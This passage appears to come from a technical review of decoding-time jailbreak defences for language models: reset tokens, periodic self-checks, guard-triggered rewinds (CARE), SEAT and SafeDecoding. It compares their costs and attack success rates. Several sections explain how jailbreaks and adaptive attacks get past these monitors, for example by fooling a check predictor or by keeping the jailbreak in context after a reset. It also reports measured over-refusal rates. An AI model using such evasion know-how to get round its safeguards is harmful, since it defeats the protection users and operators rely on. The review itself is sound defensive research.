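If RAIN takes four times the usual computation, using it to write 10,000 training replies takes as much as writing 40,000 ordinary ones. Running RAIN for every user adds the equivalent of three ordinary replies each time. By this rough calculation, training on RAIN's replies would start to save computation after about 13,300 user replies, not counting the computation for the training itself.

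The operator would lose RAIN's main attraction, which is that it leaves the weights unchanged. The training data would also include the judge's mistakes, and the trained model would no longer check its drafts during a new attack.

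## Models that undo their own output: the reset token and periodic self-checks

Training can also teach a model to keep checking its own text. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, added a reset token to two models' vocabularies and trained them to produce it once a reply had become harmful. The software then discards the reply up to that token, and the user gets only what follows, usually a refusal. Zhang and colleagues expected this to work because a model may detect harm more easily in text it has already written than in a prompt alone.

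The reset only partly rewinds the model, because the discarded text stays in its context while it writes the second attempt. Zhang, Chi and colleagues suggest that keeping the failed attempt there may help the model write a safer one.

### Training a model to reset

The researchers began with the base versions of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, which had no safety training that could affect the results. Each training example paired a better and a worse reply to the same prompt. There were 12,260 pairs of ordinary requests from the public OpenAssistant collection and 1,367 pairs from HH. The researchers used Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 2, to keep only the HH pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply, which removed about 90% of them. An earlier attempt with equal amounts of both kinds of data made the models much less helpful and hardly any safer.

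In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples. Zhang, Chi and colleagues cut each unsafe reply at random points until Llama Guard 2 labelled the fragment unsafe. Given the prompt and this fragment, the model learns to produce the reset token and then the safe reply. It isn't trained to write the fragment itself, because that would make harmful openings more likely.

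The second stage, direct preference optimisation, makes a preferred reply more probable relative to a rejected one. It uses two kinds of pair. In the first, the preferred reply is an unsafe fragment, a reset and a safe reply, and the rejected one is the full unsafe reply. The second kind discourages needless resets: the preferred reply is a safe one with no reset, and the rejected one starts safely, resets and turns unsafe. The two replies in each pair share an opening, which cancels out because the method compares ratios of probabilities. This stage therefore teaches the model what to do after a harmful opening but doesn't directly make such openings rarer.

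Llama reset on 0.2% of the test prompts after the first stage and on 49.9% after the second. Gemma's rate rose from 2.4% to 60.6%.

### Violation rates and needless resets

The main test used 1,033 harmful requests without jailbreaks, and Llama Guard 2 labelled the replies. The comparison models went through both training stages on the same data, but without resets. Llama's share of unsafe replies was 5.2% without resets and 1.5% with them, and Gemma's was 10.8% without and 6.1% with. (The paper's abstract gives Llama's starting point as 6.1%, not the 5.2% reported in its results.) On a general test of helpfulness, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 and Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

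Llama Guard 2 both selected the training examples and graded the results. If it misses some kind of harm, the model isn't trained to reset on that harm, and the test doesn't count it as a violation.

Many of the resets were unnecessary. Llama reset on half the prompts, although its comparison model gave an unsafe reply to only one in twenty. In one published example, the model declines to write a tutorial on fake news, resets, and declines again. This may be because the text after the reset is unsafe in every training pair that discourages a reset, so training never discourages replacing one safe reply with another. Zhang, Chi and colleagues describe a pair that would do this, but did not try it.

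An operator can make resets rarer without retraining by giving the reset token a negative logit bias, a number added to the token's score before the scores are converted to probabilities. A bias of b multiplies the token's odds by eᵇ, so a bias of −5 divides them by about 148. On the harmful test prompts, with one Nvidia H100 chip and no bias, users waited about a second longer for the first useful word, and the system delivered about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. A bias of −5 removed most of this slowdown and left safety about the same. At −20, the share of unsafe replies doubled to roughly 3%, which was still below the comparison model's. On ordinary requests the model seldom reset, so output per second hardly changed.

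The one-second figure doesn't account for a problem with showing the reply as the model writes it. The model can reset at any point, so no token is final until the reply ends. The operator must either risk showing harmful text before a reset erases it or hold back the whole reply until it is finished.

The benefit was larger when the software drew tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable one. With random drawing, the Llama comparison model gave unsafe replies to 14.4% of the prompts, while the model with resets did so for 2.8%. With ten tries per prompt, at least one reply was unsafe for 66% of the prompts without resets and 16% with them.

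### Attacks on the reset token

Zhang, Chi and colleagues also tested four attacks. They assumed that the attacker has the model's weights but can't put the reset token in a prompt or change its bias. The results for Llama were:

| Attack | Success without resets | Success with resets | Replies containing a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes the reply's opening | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| Optimised suffix | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
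| Suffix optimised against resets | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |
| AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |

The suffix optimised against resets is an adaptive attack. The attack program searches for one that makes harmful text likely while keeping the probability of a reset below about 0.7% after every token. Whenever the model still resets, the program adds the text written so far to its target and continues. The search took up to an hour on an H100 for each prompt, about four times the usual computation, and succeeded only slightly more often than an ordinary suffix.

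AutoDAN, which uses a language model to vary handwritten jailbreaks, worked better, although it was not designed to defeat resets. It succeeded in 37% of attempts, but only 15.5% of the replies contained no reset, so at least 21.5% of all attempts must have produced a harmful reply after a reset. The jailbreak stays in the context after a reset and can work again when the model starts over. The adaptive attack doesn't exploit this weakness, because it is based on the assumption that text after a reset is safe. A better adaptive attack could probably succeed more than 21% of the time.

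The operator could instead send a fixed refusal after every reset, an option that Zhang, Chi and colleagues mention. AutoDAN could then succeed in at most 15.5% of these attempts. But every reset on a harmless request would become a false refusal.

Restarting a long reply is also wasteful when only one sentence is toxic and the rest is harmless. Sel, Li and Wallis (2025), in *Backtracking for Safety*, train a model to return to a safer point partway through the reply. Their model names the type of violation and rewrites the harmful passage before continuing. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) avoids this rewriting by training the model to produce a token that specifies how far to go back. The operator can also make the model more or less likely to backtrack for each type of violation.

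### Asking the model at intervals

An operator who can't retrain the model can instead interrupt it to check its output. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) describes a method called progressive self-reflection. After every 32 tokens, the software gives the model a short text that begins "Let me check if the generated text is harmless or harmful" and compares the probabilities of "harmless" and "harmful" as the next word. If "harmless" is at least as probable, the software removes the added text and the model continues its reply. Otherwise, the software returns to the last point that passed a check and tries again, or sends a refusal.

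Unlike RAIN, progressive self-reflection writes one draft at a time and rewinds only after a bad verdict. It also prompts the model only once per check, so nothing cancels out any preference the model has for one of the two answer words.

A reply of 400 tokens contains 12 full intervals, so the model makes 12 extra calls, the last after token 384. The final 16 tokens go unchecked unless the operator adds a check at the end. The amount of computation depends on where the software puts the question, and the paper describes two arrangements:

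- If the question follows the reply, the software can reuse the key-value cache. With a question of about 15 tokens, the 12 checks read about 180 tokens in total.
- If part of the question comes before the reply, as in the paper's formula, the software can't reuse the cache, as with RAIN's judging prompt. Reading the reply again at every check adds up to 32 + 64 + … + 384 = 2,496 tokens, more than six times the length of the reply.

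The difference in waiting time is much smaller, because reading is fast. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation, writing 400 tokens takes at least 3.2 seconds. The checks add about 0.1 seconds in the first arrangement and 0.15 in the second. At 50 milliseconds per token, the first words appear about 1.6 seconds late if the operator holds each block of 32 tokens until it passes. Text that has passed a check is final, so the user can start reading before the reply is complete, which isn't possible with the reset token.

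### How many checks to run

The operator can limit the number of checks or continue them to the end of the reply. Phan and colleagues tried both with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training. On harmful requests where the attacker had already written the start of the reply, 77.5% of attempts succeeded without checks, 11.1% with one check and 5.9% with checks throughout. Other attacks gave more varied results:

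| Attack | No checks | One check | Checks to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 72.9% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Optimised suffix | 73.9% | 33.8% | 15.8% |
| ReNeLLM (rewrites the request and sets it in a scenario) | 80.5% | 65.8% | 23.9% |
| CodeChameleon (encrypts the request in a coding task) | 96.4% | 92.3% | 60.5% |

One check is nearly enough against AutoDAN but almost useless against CodeChameleon. More checks help when harm becomes visible only later in the reply, but they can't help when the model doesn't recognise its text as harmful, a limitation of the method that Phan and colleagues acknowledge.

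In these tests the model always chose the most probable token, so rewinding alone would have produced the same text again. A failed check therefore probably ended in a refusal, and the results don't show whether rewinding can lead to a useful answer.

To avoid unnecessary checks, Phan and colleagues trained a small network to predict how many checks a prompt needs. For each harmful training prompt, they recorded how many checks it took before the model flagged its own reply. For harmless prompts, they set the number to zero. The network takes the model's activations as input and makes its prediction before the model writes the main part of its reply. If the network predicts zero, no checks run, so an attacker can switch off the defence by making a harmful prompt look harmless to the network.

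They timed the method on harmless summarising tasks. With Llama, the whole set took 4,822 seconds with one check per reply and about 4,000 seconds with the predictor. An attack that supplied the first ten tokens of a harmful reply succeeded 10% of the time with one check and 8% with the predictor. If the predictor chose zero checks for most of the summaries, one check added about a fifth to the running time, far more than calculated above. One reason is that summaries are short, so each check is a larger share of the work. The software may also have failed to reuse the cache.

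### The test on reasoning models

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested progressive self-reflection on four open reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The test used 2,500 harmful prompts, of which 2,000 were jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak collection and 500 were expert-written requests about threats to national security and public safety. Another 2,885 prompts were harmless but likely to provoke a refusal. Four guard models judged whether each final answer was a refusal.

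| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with checks | False refusals, no defence | False refusals, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 86.9% | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 43.5% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 32.7% | 38.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 29.8% | 44.9% | 42.7% |

No model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Qwen3-8B hardly changed, perhaps because it almost never labelled its own text harmful. Olmo refused many more requests of both kinds. With the checks, Phi refused 70.6% of the harmless requests and 67.3% of the harmful ones, so on this test a refusal no longer indicated that a request was harmful.

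These prompts are unusually hard to tell apart because the jailbreaks disguise harmful requests and the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. Ordinary users would see far fewer false refusals. But the results matter for the method's central claim, because Phan and colleagues checked for side effects mainly on summaries, mathematics and exam questions, which seldom sound harmful. Scores barely changed on these tasks, which is only weak evidence about false refusals on sensitive subjects.

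Other experiments by Ri and colleagues suggest why the checks added so little. They trained a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on the first token of the thinking. It predicted whether the model would refuse with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing gives 50%. Once the first fifth of the thinking was fixed, different continuations usually led to the same decision. A check partway through therefore often comes after the decision is settled, and whatever led the model to comply may also lead it to approve its own text. All four models are moderate in size, and Ri and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones behave the same way.

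A model can also assess the request once, before it starts to reply. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) has the model rate the request for severity, practical detail, attempts to evade safety rules, and specific targets. The ratings determine how strongly a small safety-trained model can influence the reply. The "neuron" is a running total of the disagreement between the two models, in which older disagreement fades, and the small model intervenes only when the total passes a threshold. The method never rewinds, and Shen and colleagues timed it only against another method that uses a small safety model, so there is no measured comparison with the reset token or periodic checks.

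### Paying in training or at run time

With the reset token, most of the extra computation for the check happens during training. The token is one more entry in the vocabulary, so considering a reset takes no extra call. A harmless 400-token reply without a reset takes 400 steps, the same as without the defence, whereas periodic self-reflection adds 12 calls even if every check passes.

The reset token requires the developer to change the model's weights. A company that runs another developer's model may lack the right or the means to do this, and a developer who has just finished testing a model may not want to alter it. The training also has to be repeated for each new model. Periodic checks can protect a model without changing its weights, as long as the operator can read its token probabilities and control where it continues writing. Only the optional predictor needs retraining for a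 new model, because it depends on that model's internal activations.

A frozen model also keeps its existing judgement of what is harmful. Training can teach a model to reset on kinds of harm it previously missed, if the labelled examples include them. With periodic self-reflection, the operator can ask more often or reword the question, but Qwen3-8B's unchanged results suggest that this may help little if the model classifies its harmful text as harmless. An operator who can't retrain such a model needs a separate judge, such as a guard model that triggers the rewind.

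## CARE: a guard model triggers the rewind

In CARE, a separate guard model reads the reply while the target model writes it and decides when to rewind. The user sees the text after a short delay, so the software can erase a bad passage before anyone reads it. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Alibaba, tested the method on Alibaba's chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They presented *CARE* at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

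### The buffer and the loop

The software holds back the latest b tokens (40 in the main tests) in a buffer and shows the user everything before them. Every b/2 tokens, the guard reads the request and the whole reply so far and labels the reply safe or unsafe.

With this spacing, the guard checks each token twice before the user sees it, because the token stays in the buffer while the model writes the next 40. At the second check, the guard can also read at least 20 of the tokens that follow, which helps when a phrase becomes harmful only in context.

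An unsafe verdict starts a loop:

1. The software deletes all b tokens in the buffer and truncates the target model's key-value cache at the same point.
2. The target model writes b new tokens, usually under an intervention, meaning a change to its probabilities or its context that should make the new passage safer.
3. The guard judges the new text. If it is still unsafe, the software deletes it and tries again, up to N times.

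N was 5 in the main tests, so the model could rewrite at most N × b = 200 tokens. After N failures, the software lets the reply continue, so CARE as tested has no veto. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful reply can get through this way and suggest sending a refusal instead, but they did not test that.

### Three interventions

Contrastive decoding compares the target model with a deliberately bad one. Hu and colleagues used a version of the same Qwen model without its safety training, and instructed it to obey every request and ignore moral and legal limits. For each candidate token, the software subtracts α times the bad model's score from the target model's score, then converts the results to probabilities. An α of 0 leaves the target model's probabilities unchanged, while an α of 1 makes a token's new probability proportional to the target model's probability divided by the bad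 model's.

This ratio can favour meaningless tokens. Suppose both models give the word "the" a probability of 0.5, so its ratio is 1. If the target model gives a meaningless token a probability of two in a million and the bad model gives it one in a million, that token's ratio is 2, and the software ranks it above "the".

Reward-guided decoding, which Hu and colleagues adapted from an earlier method called ARGS, uses the guard to score individual tokens. At each step, the software considers only the target model's ten most probable tokens, so it can't choose a very improbable one. The guard rates how safe the reply would be with each candidate added, and the software adds β times this rating to the candidate's score. The drawback is that the guard has to assess ten continuations for every token, or 400 for a 40-token buffer.

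In the third intervention, which Hu and colleagues call introspection, the target model criticizes its own rejected reply. In a separate prompt, the software shows the model the request and the reply, and asks for a brief self-criticism that begins "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The software puts up to the first b tokens of this text into the empty buffer. If the text is shorter than b tokens, the model continues from it until the buffer is full.

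The user sees the self-critique because it becomes part of the reply. In one published example, the model starts explaining how to make a walkway slippery, breaks off mid-sentence, apologises, and then explains how to make a walkway safer. Another reply, about finding out where a girl lives, contains three such apologies. Only the deleted text is hidden from the user, although Hu and colleagues describe the whole process as invisible.

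### Rewinding alone does little

The tests used direct questions, not jailbreaks, from BeaverTails, a collection that covers many kinds of harm. To measure quality, GPT-4o compared each reply with one of its own, and a score of 50 means the two were about equally good. A model with 7 billion parameters wouldn't normally match GPT-4o, so these scores are more useful for comparing the rows than for judging the model.

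| Method | Harmful replies | Quality | Average wait tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 12.28% | – | – |
| Contrastive decoding on every token (α = 1) | 6.55% | 0.01 | – |
| Reward-guided decoding on every token (β = 10) | 11.59% | 53.12 | – |
| Rewind and plain resampling | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Rewind and contrastive decoding (α = 1) | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.71 |
| Rewind and reward-guided decoding (β = 10) | 6.59% | 56.20 | 61.06 |
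| Rewind and self-critique | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |

Plain resampling, in which the model draws again from the same probabilities, removed less than a fifth of the harmful replies even with five attempts, while self-critique removed almost two thirds. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 4% with plain resampling and 18% with self-critique.

Resampling probably fails because the model continues from the same request and lead-in, so it tends to write the same kind of text again. The sampling settings also allowed little variety, since they limited each choice to at most the 20 most probable tokens. The guard judges the whole reply, but the rewind replaces only the last 40 tokens. If the text already shown to the user is harmful enough for an unsafe verdict, no new buffer is likely to pass.

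The inserted words account for much of the improvement. When the software put only the fixed phrase "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized" into the buffer and let the model continue, harmful replies fell to 6.09%. Asking the model to criticize itself, without the fixed phrase, lowered them to 5.79%, and doing both lowered them to 4.53%. Replacing the apology with "...wait" worked about as well, at 4.44%. Qi and colleagues similarly found that a few words of refusal at the start of a reply greatly change what the model writes next.

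Inserted words can also work without any rewind. Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich (2025), in *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs*, trained a small classifier on the target model's internal activations. When it detects harm, the software replaces the latest token with a hidden apology and an instruction to be safe, then repeats the last few visible tokens so the visible text still reads smoothly. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, forcing every reply to a harmful request to open with a phrase such as "Sure, here is a". Unsafe replies fell from 55.4% to 25.0%, and the time per token rose by about a third.

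On an uncensored version of the same model, unsafe replies fell only from 82.7% to 72.3%. The apology therefore seems to depend on refusals the model has already learned. Without a rewind, any harmful text written before the apology stays on the user's screen.

The CARE tests also suggest that a strong intervention should be rare. Contrastive decoding on every token roughly halved the share of harmful replies, but quality fell from 64.5 to nearly zero even on questions that the undefended model answered harmlessly. Applying it only after a rewind kept quality at 49.63, because most replies never triggered one. Reward-guided decoding lost less quality when applied to every token, probably because it considers only plausible tokens.

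### The guard also scores the results

CARE uses HarmBench-Llama-2-13b-cls, a classifier with 13 billion parameters, as its guard during generation. The paper's appendix shows that the same model also produced the harmful-reply percentages, so the 4.53% is the share of finished replies that the guard still rejected. Any harm that the guard misses is therefore left out of the count, as with Llama Guard 2 in the reset-token tests.

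If an operator replaced every reply that used up its five attempts with a refusal, the measured rate of harm would fall to nearly zero, no matter how many harmful replies the guard had missed. Hu and colleagues report no safety ratings from people or from a second guard, so the true rate of harm is unknown.

This overlap also makes some comparisons unfair. Contrastive decoding on every token gets one attempt, while the version with rewinds can retry until an output passes the scoring model, which may explain part of the difference between 6.55% and 4.57%. The difference in quality is more reliable because GPT-4o judged it.

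Self-critique may also benefit from the guard's instructions, under which text that merely discusses or reacts to harmful behaviour does not count as harmful. An apology in the middle of a reply might therefore make a safe verdict more likely, even if some harmful detail remains.

### What the wait-token measure counts

Hu and colleagues measure delay in tokens so that the result doesn't depend on their hardware. For a reply with r rewinds, the number of wait tokens is

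w = b × (1 + r)

The user waits for b tokens before the first words appear, and for another b tokens after each rewind. The first wait doesn't delay the end of the reply, because the software can release the whole buffer as soon as the model finishes. A rewind does delay the end, and no new text appears while the model rewrites the passage.

With b = 40, the average of 57.06 wait tokens for self-critique corresponds to about 43 rewinds per 100 replies. Most users probably waited less than the average. At 50 milliseconds per token, the wait is 2 seconds for a reply without a rewind (40 wait tokens) and 12 seconds for one with five rewinds (240 wait tokens).

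Plain resampling has the longest average wait in the table, 66.15 tokens, although it changes the least. That wait corresponds to about 65 rewinds per 100 replies. If every reply that ended up harmful had used all five attempts, those replies would account for about 50 of the 65 rewinds, so most of the extra waiting would have failed to prevent a harmful reply.

The measure leaves out the guard's own running time. The guard is nearly twice as large as the target model and has to read the growing reply every 20 tokens. In the tests, Hu and colleagues kept it in ordinary memory or on disk and moved it to the graphics chip for each check. At two bytes per parameter, the guard takes up 26 gigabytes, so each move would take about a second at 25 gigabytes a second. An operator would presumably keep the guard on a chip permanently.

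The wait-token count also doesn't reflect how much computation each intervention needs per buffer. Contrastive decoding runs a second 7-billion-parameter model for every new token, and in reward-guided decoding the guard must make 400 assessments per buffer. For self-critique, the target model reads one extra prompt and then writes at its usual speed. The table shows only a 4-token difference between self-critique and reward-guided decoding, but the difference in seconds is probably much larger.

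### Longer buffers or more attempts

An operator who can accept more delay could allow more attempts or hold back more text in a longer buffer. Hu and colleagues tried both with self-critique. With more attempts, the share of harmful replies levelled off near 4.5% while the wait kept growing. With one attempt and longer buffers, the share fell to about 1% at an average of 120 wait tokens. Quality declined gradually in both cases.

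A longer buffer probably works better because the rewind removes more of the lead-in to the harmful passage. It also leaves more room for the self-critique, which the software cuts off at b tokens. Extra attempts, by contrast, all start from the same place. But a longer buffer delays every reply, including harmless ones, while extra attempts delay only the replies that the guard rejects.

The settings behind the 1% figure are unclear. The longest buffer the paper lists for this experiment is 60 tokens. With one attempt per reply, the formula gives an average of 120 only if every reply needed a rewind, but the undefended model gave harmful replies to only about one question in eight. The paper also gives two buffer sizes, 20 and 40, for the test with more attempts. The results therefore support longer buffers in general, but an operator can't tell from them which length to choose.

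Hu and colleagues also tested a variant that needs less computation. After the first unsafe verdict, the software rewinds once, uses contrastive decoding for the rest of the reply, and stops running the guard. With α = 1, 3.54% of replies were harmful, compared with 4.57% for the full loop, but quality fell from 49.63 to 45.41. Long stretches of strong contrastive decoding may make the text too incoherent to be harmful. With weaker settings, the full loop produced slightly fewer harmful replies than the variant.

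The variant's reported wait is about 40 tokens, which by the formula would mean no rewinds. If the software rewound one reply in eight, the average should be 45, so the reported figure seems to omit the second wait. Repetition also helped little in this test. With plain resampling (α = 0), 10.72% of replies were harmful after one attempt and 10.06% after up to five.

### Where a rewind should land

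CARE always goes back b tokens, because the guard's verdict applies to the whole text and doesn't identify which passage caused it to be flagged. Suppose the model writes "Here are the steps" at token 60, agreeing to help, and the guard first flags the text at token 140. A 40-token rewind returns to token 100, which leaves the agreement in place. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* trains the model to indicate how far to go back, but this changes the model's weights.

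*RBCBF*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes using the risk that has built up along the reply to choose where to rewind to. The method treats a violation at the end as the result of many smaller contributions, finds the stretch of text where the decisive ones occurred, and rewinds to that point. It then corrects the next-token probabilities to satisfy several safety rules at once. The "barrier control" in the paper's title comes from control engineering, where a controller keeps a machine such as a car out of dangerous states.

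The claims for RBCBF rest on its abstract, which reports fewer harmful replies and fewer repeated violations than earlier rewinding methods, but gives no formulas, figures or timings. The idea would address the problem in the example but conflict with showing text early, because the operator would have to hold back 80 tokens to return from token 140 to token 60 without the user noticing.

### SEAT: several replies at once

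SEAT also adds up risk along the text, but it never rewinds, so it doesn't have to choose a point to return to. The target model writes four replies in parallel, and the software returns the one with the best final safety score. It refuses only if all four score below a threshold at the same step. Tan, Dong and colleagues presented the method at ACL, a conference on language processing, in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation* (2026).

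At each step, a reward model with 1 billion parameters scores all candidate tokens in a single pass, and the software converts each score to a safety probability s between 0 and 1. The risk of the step is

U = Σ p × (1 − s)

where p is the target model's probability for a token and the sum covers the most probable candidates. The software smooths this risk along each reply:

R (new) = 0.8 × R (old) + 0.2 × U

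R starts at zero. The reply's safety score is then

S = 0.8 × e^(−γR) + 0.2 × e^(−0.3z)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the reply's R exceeds the average of the four, and γ sets how strongly R counts. The software refuses when S is below 0.75 for all four replies.

Smoothing prevents a single alarming word, such as "kill" in a question about ending a computer process, from causing a refusal. In Tan and colleagues' measurements, U averaged 0.43 on harmless prompts that sound harmful and 0.72 on harmful ones. Their list of settings omits γ, but a value of 0.65 would put the limit for R at about 0.58, midway between these averages. If R is at 0.43 in a harmless reply and one token has a risk of 0.9, R rises only to 0.52 and the reply continues. If every token in a harmful reply has a risk of 0.72, R exceeds the limit at the eighth token.

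However, the latest ten tokens carry nearly 90% of the weight in R, so small amounts of risk spread over a long reply don't build up. The paper also has a proof that smoothing gives a better bound on attack success for the same rate of false refusals, but the bound isn't useful at realistic settings. For 100 steps and a false refusal rate of 5%, the proof requires a threshold at least 1.3 above the average risk of harmless prompts. R can never exceed 1, so a defence with that threshold would never refuse anything.

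The experiments are better evidence. With one part of the score removed, the false refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, was 41% with smoothing and 93% without it. The full method reduced attack success sharply on three open models with weak safety training:

| Model | Defence | Optimised suffix | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco | None | 100% | 98% | 76% | 100% |
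| Guanaco | SEAT | 22% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Falcon | None | 90% | 86% | 70% | 98% |
| Falcon | SEAT | 8% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Dolphin | None | 94% | 98% | 78% | 100% |
| Dolphin | SEAT | 8% | 6% | 10% | 16% |

DeepInception hides the request inside several layers of fiction. With SEAT, the four attacks succeeded 0% to 6% of the time on Vicuna 7B. The model also refused 3% of the harmless requests in XSTest and 9% of those in OR-Bench, a similar collection. On Llama-2-chat 7B, the attacks succeeded 2% to 8% of the time, but the model refused 26% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench.

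Here too the judge and the scorer are related, since the reward model is a retrained small Llama Guard model and another small Llama Guard model classified which attacks had succeeded. But Tan and colleagues also had a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters rate the replies from 1 (safe) to 5 (unsafe). With SEAT, the averages for Vicuna and Llama-2 were between 1.0 and 1.6, which makes these results more convincing than CARE's.

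The refusal threshold must be set carefully. On attacks and harmless requests that Tan and colleagues had not used before, a threshold of 0.75 gave 5% attack success and 4% false refusals. At 0.70, attack success rose to 16%, and at 0.80, false refusals rose to 17%. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could design prompts to exploit a fixed threshold, but they did not test such an attack.

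On a mixture of 70% ordinary, 20% harmless but suspicious-sounding and 10% harmful prompts, a reply took 29.2 seconds on average with SEAT and 23.3 seconds without it. For ordinary prompts alone, the times were 31.4 and 22.8 seconds. Replies to harmful prompts took slightly less time with SEAT, presumably because a refusal ends the reply early.

These times make the method look less demanding than it is on a busy server. Four replies of equal length take about four times the arithmetic of one, but the chip can process them as one batch. That works well for a single user on an otherwise idle chip, whereas a busy server would have used the same capacity for other people. The user also sees nothing until the software picks one of the four replies at the end. CARE, by contrast, can show its first words after 40 tokens.

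SEAT's speed also depends on its special reward model. When Tan and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary guard model, the average time on Vicuna under the suffix attack rose from 22 seconds to 51 with a 1-billion-parameter guard and 113 with an 8-billion-parameter guard. The attack succeeded 2% of the time with either of the smaller models and 4% with the 8-billion-parameter guard.

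## SafeDecoding: a second model rules out individual tokens

A rewind can only happen after a harmful passage exists, whereas SafeDecoding (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) acts while the software is still choosing the next token. It runs a second copy of the target model, which the paper calls the expert, trained to refuse harmful requests. It combines the two models' probabilities so that the expert can rule out a token before it enters the reply.

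SafeDecoding reports the first-word probabilities of Vicuna 7B under an attack with an optimised suffix. "Sure" was by far the most probable word, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often open a refusal, were still among the top candidates. Because the attack had made a refusal unlikely but still possible, a defence could work by raising the probabilities of those three words and lowering that of "Sure".

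### Training the expert

To train the expert, Xu and colleagues collected 36 harmful requests in 18 categories, had the target model answer each one twice, and kept only the answers that GPT-4 classed as refusals. This gave at most 72 examples, and training took less than a minute. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, so an operator can keep one copy of the large model in memory and add the extra weights when the expert runs.

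The examples come from the target model because the two models have to rank similar tokens highly. Training the expert on a public dataset would change its style, and the few tokens that both models still ranked highly might make no sense in the sentence.

The expert can't replace the target model because it also refuses many harmless requests. On MT-Bench, a helpfulness test scored out of 10, Vicuna scored 6.70 and its expert 3.46.

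### How the expert vetoes a token

At each protected step, the software ranks all tokens by probability, once for each model. It takes the top k from both lists and increases k until at least five tokens appear in both. Only these shared tokens can come next. Each gets the score

p + α(p′ − p)

where p is the target model's probability for the token, p′ is the expert's, and α sets the expert's influence. Xu and colleagues used α = 3. The table gives invented probabilities for two prompts.

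| Prompt | First word | p | p′ | Score with α = 1 | Score with α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Sure" | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −1.25 |
| A | "I" (opens a refusal) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| B | "Sure" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| B | "I" (opens a refusal) | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.10 |

The formula can also be written as αp′ − (α − 1)p. With α between 0 and 1, the score is a weighted average of the two probabilities and can't be negative. Once α is above 1, a higher p lowers the score, which becomes negative when p′ is less than (1 − 1/α)p. With α = 3, this rules out any token whose probability under the expert is less than two thirds of its probability under the target model.

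On prompt B, the expert alone (α = 1) would begin with "Sure", but with α = 3 the drop in its probability from 0.90 to 0.50 rules the word out. This may be why SafeDecoding stopped more attacks than the expert alone. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded in 18% of attempts against the expert and 4% against SafeDecoding.

The same rule can penalise a harmless request if training has made the expert slightly more likely to refuse it. The shared list gives some protection, because it usually excludes refusal words that the target model ranks very low.

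In the tests, the software always chose the token with the highest score, so it couldn't choose one with a negative score if any other candidate had a positive score. The veto is weaker if the software draws tokens at random. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, suggest converting the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which never gives a probability of zero. If "Sure" and "I" were the only candidates for prompt A, "Sure" would still have about a 3% chance of being chosen.

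### Why it covers only two tokens

SafeDecoding applies this rule to the first two tokens and then lets the target model continue alone. Xu and colleagues stop there because using the rule throughout would make replies too cautious and would require running both models for every token. They expected two tokens to be enough because earlier attacks had worked by making the model begin its reply by agreeing.

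In a 400-token reply, the expert processes the prompt and adds two decoding steps to the usual 400. Xu and colleagues measured 7% more time per token on Vicuna and 3% more on Llama-2. *Root Defense Strategies* (Zeng, Shang and colleagues, 2025) later reported a much larger slowdown on Vicuna 7B, from 41.7 to 32.0 tokens per second. But a defence that only adds a reminder to the prompt was just as slow in that test, so the test software probably caused the slowdown.

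### Results from 2024 and later re-tests

The original tests used models from 2023. Dolphin is an "uncensored" version of Llama-2, whose developer removed most of its tendency to refuse.

| Attack | Vicuna, without → with | Llama-2, without → with | Dolphin, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 100% → 4% | 32% → 0% | 96% → 24% |
| AutoDAN | 88% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 98% → 40% |
| PAIR | 88% → 4% | 18% → 4% | 82% → 64% |
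| DeepInception | 100% → 0% | 10% → 0% | 100% → 100% |

SafeDecoding did worst on Dolphin, which provides few refusals for the expert to promote. Even these improvements may be overstated, because Xu and colleagues tested the defended model against the first three attacks using prompts optimised for Llama-2.

In the SafeDecoding evaluation, an attack counted as a failure if the reply contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This favours a defence that pushes the model to open with such phrases. On Guanaco, another LLaMA derivative, the DeepInception attack succeeded 2% of the time by this count, yet GPT-4 gave the replies an average harm score of 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 5. On Vicuna, the average scores for the attacks in the table were between 1.08 and 1.22, so the large reductions in attack success on that model seem real.

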